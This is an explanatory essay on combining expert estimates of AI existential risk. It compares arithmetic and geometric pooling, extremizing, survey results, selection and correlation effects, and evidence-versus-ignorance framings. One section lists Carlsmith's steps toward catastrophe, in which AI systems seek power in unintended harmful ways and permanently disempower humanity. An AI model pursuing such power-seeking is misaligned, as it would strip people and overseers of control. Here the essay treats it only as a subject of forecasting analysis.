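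One commenter suggested scaling up the three numbers so that they sum to 100%. Mennen answered that the first event's probability would then rise from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about the other two. Elkin and Pettigrew give a case in which rescaling changes a probability that two people agree on. Rodrigo and Stefan both put the chance of a dry day at 50%, but Rodrigo thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and Stefan thinks the reverse. Pooling geometrically over all three kinds of weather and rescaling puts the chance of a dry day at about 51.5%.

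Sevilla at first counted Mennen's example against his own method, then decided that merging outcomes was not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning and that pooled probabilities need not stay consistent under it. That is hard to accept for p(doom), because if a survey splits doom into several causes, readers will want the total, and the total shouldn't depend on how the survey divided the causes.

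The arithmetic mean always passes this test, but no method has every attractive property. Elkin and Pettigrew report a proof that only an arithmetic mean, weighted or unweighted, both preserves any probability on which everyone agrees and depends only on the estimates for the event in question. However, an arithmetic mean with fixed weights can't satisfy external Bayesianity unless one person gets all the weight.

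### What the number is for

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, thought the right average depended on the decision. Suppose one project is certain to produce 10 units of good. Another will produce 500 units if it succeeds, and two experts put its chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The risky project is worth more than the certain one if we use the arithmetic mean of the two estimates (about 5%, or 25 units), but less if we use the geometric mean (about 1%, or 5 units).

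If the doubtful expert says one in a billion instead, someone using the geometric mean would reject the project even for a prize of 500,000 units. Ord thought this was crazy when an equally trusted expert still gives the project a 10% chance.

Ord did not conclude that the arithmetic mean is always best. Suppose the same 10% and 0.1% are two experts' estimates of the yearly chance that an institution fails. The arithmetic mean implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean implies about 100. Ord would instead calculate the expected lifespan under each estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505 years.

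Sevilla replied that Ord was in effect assuming that one expert had the right model and the other the wrong one, and he agreed that the arithmetic mean is correct in that case. For example, someone might put p(doom) at 60% if AI systems turn out to seek power and at 2% if they don't. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the overall estimate is the arithmetic mean, 31%. For experts' all-things-considered views, Sevilla still favoured the geometric mean, though he admitted that his argument for this was poor.

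Outliers cause trouble for both averages. A LessWrong commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance that a random lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. Another commenter replied with the same ten numbers as estimates of the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the sequence's length that it is rare, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the covid virus. No formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both cases.

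Ord showed the same thing with three cards. A jack, a queen and a king are dealt to players A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A looks at their own card and says that C has a 50% chance of winning, so A doesn't hold the king. B looks at their own card and also says 50%, so B doesn't hold it either. C must therefore hold the king, and the correct combination of 50% and 50% is 100%.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended the heavy weight the geometric mean puts on tiny probabilities, arguing that competent forecasters assign them only when they have overwhelming evidence. Ord answered that scientists often run a calculation, get one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

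*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2023) shows how much the choice of average depends on whether the experts are calibrated. If an expert who says 0.1% is calibrated, that estimate reflects strong evidence, while a colleague's 50% reflects no evidence either way, so the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%, is more sensible than the arithmetic mean of 25%. Without calibration, one expert who gives a minuscule probability to something that then happens can make the pooled forecast's score arbitrarily bad. Nobody can check whether people who give very low or very high values for p(doom) are calibrated, so the geometric mean's sensitivity to those values is a risk as well as a strength.

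### When to extremize

An extremized pool can be higher or lower than every estimate in it. The justification is that forecasters may hold different evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out which rule is exactly right in several situations. If two people start from 50%, find entirely separate evidence and both arrive at 80%, the right method is to multiply their odds of 4:1, which gives 16:1, or 94%. If they have seen the same evidence, the right method is the geometric mean, which leaves the answer at 80%.

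Multiplying the odds of n people is the same as raising the geometric mean of those odds to the power n. A power between 1 and n therefore suits people whose evidence partly overlaps. With a power of 3, the doom estimates of 1%, 10% and 90% would combine to 1%.

Choosing the power usually requires knowing how much the evidence overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found a way to choose it without that knowledge. They imagined an opponent who sees the pooling method and then chooses what each expert knows to make the method perform as badly as possible, provided that each further expert adds less than the one before. Ord's cards violate this condition because A's answer raises C's chance from 33% to 50%, and B's then raises it to 100%. Under a strong version of the condition, when there are many experts, the best guarantee comes from multiplying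 the average's distance from the experts' starting point by about 1.73. Under a weaker version, no method can guarantee better results than picking an expert at random.

The prior, or starting point, matters a great deal for small probabilities. Suppose two experts start at 1% and both rise to 10%. Ordinary extremizing moves their pooled estimate away from 50%, so a power of 1.5 lowers it to 3.6%, even though both experts found reasons to be more worried. Moving it away from 1% with the same power raises it to 27%. According to Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the better guarantee is impossible to achieve without knowing the prior.

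Sevilla tested the method on his 899 Metaculus questions. Extremizing away from 50% improved the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36% improved it to 0.106. But 36% was the share of those questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly beforehand. The theorem is also about estimates of quantities, and Sevilla himself extended it to log odds. Neyman advised him that the power should ultimately be chosen using data rather than the theorem.

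Simon M objected that some power will always improve a set of past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a power that suited the old forecasts would make new ones too extreme. He tested this by choosing the best power for each 100 questions and applying it to the questions that followed. Over the latest 200 or so questions, the results were almost the same as the plain geometric mean's. He also thought extremizing made less sense when forecasters can see one another's numbers, because they then share more of their evidence.

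All of these objections apply to p(doom). There are no past outcomes from which to choose a power, people disagree about the prior, and many of those who give estimates have read the same arguments.

### Choosing an average

In October 2021 Sevilla published a more qualified rule. He would use the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for all-things-considered views. If some estimates are badly calibrated outliers, he would drop them or take the median. He would extremize only where a group has a record of underconfidence.

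Tammet and colleagues simulated the loss from choosing the wrong average, measured in bits of logarithmic score. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The table shows the average loss per question from pooling two estimates, compared with knowing the correct probability.

| Situation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
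| One of two accounts applies, nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Two people have separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both people double their proper log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Someone who loses 0.089 bits on each of ten even-odds bets would end up with about half as much money as a person who used the right rule. The geometric mean is never the worst of the three, which supports Sevilla's choice of it as the default.

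The geometric mean of odds can do much worse than the arithmetic mean of probabilities when estimates are extreme. If one of two equally likely accounts gives 90% and the other 0.01%, the correct answer is their arithmetic mean, about 45%. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.9%, which has an expected logarithmic score about 1.3 bits worse.

People who put p(doom) at 90% and people who put it at 1% often disagree about a few basic claims, such as whether current methods can make a powerful AI safe. At most one side is right about each claim, which favours the arithmetic mean. Sevilla's case for the geometric mean applies to people who have already taken one another's views into account, but people who had done that and trusted one another's judgement would seldom still disagree so much. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer choice when estimates vary widely, especially if the result will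 be used in an expected-value calculation like Ord's.

Better weights may still help more than a better average, as they did on Metaculus. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined AI models' forecasts using weights learned from separate questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, though each group had about 70 pairs on average. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Learning such weights requires many questions with known answers, which nobody can collect for human extinction.

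## What does a combined p(doom) show?

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

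AI researchers have given lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question, which set no time limit, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

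In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 specialists in various risks. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their median forecasts for AI, which the table shows beside the results of the two surveys.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
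|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
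| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |

Only rows with the same outcome and deadline are directly comparable. The summit question was the broadest, since it covered every cause and, unlike the tournament, counted futures in which people survive but lose control. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was significantly likely.

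The specialists' own median quadrupled when the outcome changed from extinction to mass death. Assumptions about AI progress matter about as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Averaging 25%, 5% and 0.38% does not give the probability of any particular event.

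### Superforecasters or AI specialists?

The tournament's two groups answered the same question, but the specialists' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups' short-term accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer either estimate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found the groups almost equally accurate overall.

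Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, specialists had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For one of those results, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, specialists had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI.

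Suppose someone initially trusted the two groups equally and now counts the results of the four AI tests as one piece of evidence, because they all depend on the same general progress. The specialists gave those results about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the specialists' weight rises from 50% to 72%. The weighted arithmetic mean of the two extinction forecasts then rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

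Even this small change assumes that people who foresee AI progress also foresee its consequences. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. After the tournament, it also asked them for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do, which the 38 questions didn't test.

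Better short-term questions may not exist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, AI-risk sceptics and worried forecasters debated and looked for short-term questions that would divide them. Neither side moved much. They were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, and the institute expected one of the best short-term questions they found to narrow that gap by about one point.

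The tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say on forecasts that nobody can score in time. The specialists who did this best had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. But there were just five of them, and skill at guessing other people's opinions may have little to do with forecasting AI accurately. Superforecasters beat specialists at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

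The resolved questions are a reason to listen to AI specialists about how fast AI will improve, but they provide very little evidence about whether 3% or 0.38% is the better forecast for 2100.

### Can uncertainty make the risk smaller?

In 2022 a health economist who posts as Froolow entered an essay in the Future Fund's contest that set out to "dissolve" AI risk. The word came from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method on the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Froolow started from a chain of steps that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had published in 2021, adapted it to the contest's question, and assumed that someone does build AGI:

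1. People have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. Making such systems safe turns out to be hard.
3. Nobody deliberately orders an AI to wipe out humanity, which would be misuse and not loss of control.
4. Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.
5. They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

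Each of the six steps has a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the risk. Froolow asked readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten for their probabilities, and 42 replied. Multiplying one central estimate for each step gave a risk of 18.7%.

Froolow then ran a simulation. For each step, the program picked one respondent's answer at random, so one run might use Alice's answer for step 1 and Bob's for step 2. It multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the runs was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure.

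Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and an answer of 100% for the sixth step doesn't raise that.

An employee of the foundation behind the contest, who had no part in judging it, objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to average over worlds we might be living in. Suppose half of the possible worlds carry a 20% risk and half carry 1%. Out of 1,000 such worlds, we should expect doom in 100 of the 500 riskier worlds and 5 of the other 500, or 10.5% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.8%, and anyone who bet at those odds would expect to lose money. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's runs was about 9.6%, above the 7% that the Future Fund had said would significantly change its thinking.

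Froolow replied that neither average was clearly right and that the spread of results mattered more than any summary of it. On this view, a plan based on the average may suit no actual world, just as trousers made for the average number of legs, which is slightly below two, would fit no one. A funder should instead make separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds, and fund research into which one we live in.

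The objector replied that a 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. The choice of description matters to the value of a safety project only if the split is over something the project can't change. If the project might itself turn a world with a 99.1% risk into one with a 0.1% risk, the second description understates the project's value.

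Another commenter questioned the shuffling of answers. Suppose Aida gives 10% for every step and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's total risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the arithmetic mean of the two is 47%. If we instead pick one of their answers at random for each step, the arithmetic mean of the results is only 2.6%, because most runs include several of Aida's low answers. Shuffling is harmless if a person's answers to different steps are unrelated, but someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the rest.

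Froolow found only modest correlations in the survey, which partly reassured the commenter, but those correlations still had a large effect. When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, so shuffling the answers had removed almost half of the risk. Taking the geometric mean then removed most of what was left. Without either step, the survey gives roughly the 15% the Future Fund had started with. Froolow was right that opinions about AI risk vary widely and that many imply a low risk, but the 1.6% comes from the method, not from anything the respondents believed.

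### Copied estimates

All of these averages treat each answer as a separate judgement. Suppose one person estimates 90%, three others copy it, and a fifth person independently says 1%. The geometric mean of odds for the five is:

(9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/99)^(1/5) ≈ 2.31, or 70%

Counting the copied estimate once gives:

(9 × 1/99)^(1/2) ≈ 0.30, or 23%

The arithmetic mean does no better, falling from 72% to 46%.

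Real copying is usually partial, because people read the same essays and then adjust the numbers a little. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent people that a group of n is worth when the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors, ρ, is 0.1, the estimates of the 59 people at the summit are about as informative as nine independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, they are about as informative as two, and inviting another thousand people would hardly help. Nobody knows ρ for p(doom), since measuring it would require knowing the errors.

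Kauk's study is an extreme case. He put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably echo what people have written. Someone who saw only the 241 numbers might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

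People who never speak to one another can also start from the same figures. The tournament gave participants reading material on AI risk that listed earlier forecasts and surveys. In a separate test, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the question included different example figures and asked for odds instead of a percentage.

### Who ends up in the sample

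People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it. Suppose 1,000 people read the same arguments and form estimates ranging from 1% to 30%, mostly because their temperaments differ. If the 100 most worried take jobs in AI safety, a survey of the field will produce a high p(doom) whether the true risk is large or small.

The summit survey attracted this criticism at once. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for a shared outlook, pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one outlook but thought many had answered before reading the memos. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives another example. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer fell in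 the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

In a sceptical 2023 essay, Nuño Sempere argued that selection also affects which arguments people find and pass on. A community that hires people to think about AI doom will find more reasons to expect it than a community of sceptics would, and sceptics have little incentive to spend years writing replies.

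Selection doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, because some of them joined the field after following the arguments further than others had. In Froolow's survey, respondents who called themselves experts thought there was about a three-in-four chance that we couldn't stop a misbehaving AI, while the others gave roughly even odds. Froolow attributed the difference to selection, but the experts may also have known more about the problem.

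AI Impacts tried to avoid selection bias by writing to every researcher it could reach from six publication venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts can't be the cause of that figure. But this check relies on the people who had thought least about the question, and they may have meant little more by 5% than "unlikely".

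### Discounting one's own argument

Someone who knows about these problems might form an inside view and then adjust it for other people's views. Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, describes doing this twice. In 2025 he assigned probabilities to eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, and arrived at a p(doom) of 37.5%. This seemed far too high to him, so he cut it to 3.38%, because past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters weren't very worried, and neither AI developers nor senior officials seemed to be.

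A year later he called the size of that discount a mistake. He decided that most failed prophecies came from cranks and not from leading experts in the relevant field, and that survivors can never observe an earlier human extinction, so its absence tells them little. Developers' willingness to build AI didn't show that they thought it safe either, and some of them had since issued public warnings. He kept only the superforecasters, whose median in 2026 was 0.88% for AI killing over 10% of people by 2050. He gave them a weight of 60%, down from 80%, partly because they had missed the olympiad result. His inside view had meanwhile risen to 42.22%:

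0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Robins also counted some of the same evidence twice in his original discounts. He cut his own figure once because past predictions of doom had failed and again because superforecasters gave low estimates. But superforecasters know about those failures, and their estimates presumably reflect them.

The new figure is no more reliable than its weights, which Robins calls largely arbitrary. With last year's 80% weight, the result would be 9.1%. If he had kept the 60% weight but averaged the log odds, it would be 4.9%. The choice of how to defer could change the figure by more than twelve percentage points, whereas the new evidence about AI changed his inside view by less than five.

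### Reporting ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not show how much of it rests on evidence. His example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so Lohn puts the "Belief" in a star at 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6.

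For AI, an expert would divide 100% among three things: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The ordinary probability ignores I:

p = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 25%, N = 75% and no ignorance has the same p(doom), 25%, as an expert with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. The first expert claims to know the odds, while the second has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

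This changes how estimates combine. Take two experts with separate evidence who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance in both cases, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, a standard rule keeps only the cases where the two agree:

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4.2%

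The same two statements can therefore support a combined figure above both or far below both. When experts share their evidence, their estimates should be combined using something closer to an average, as with ordinary probabilities.

Lohn admits that experts would be guessing these numbers too, and that the rules for combining them can disagree or produce paradoxes. A risk range of 0.1% to 99.7% is also little help to a funder. The brief is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could both have a Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptic has a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the worried expert has almost none. They would do better to discuss that evidence than to average their numbers.
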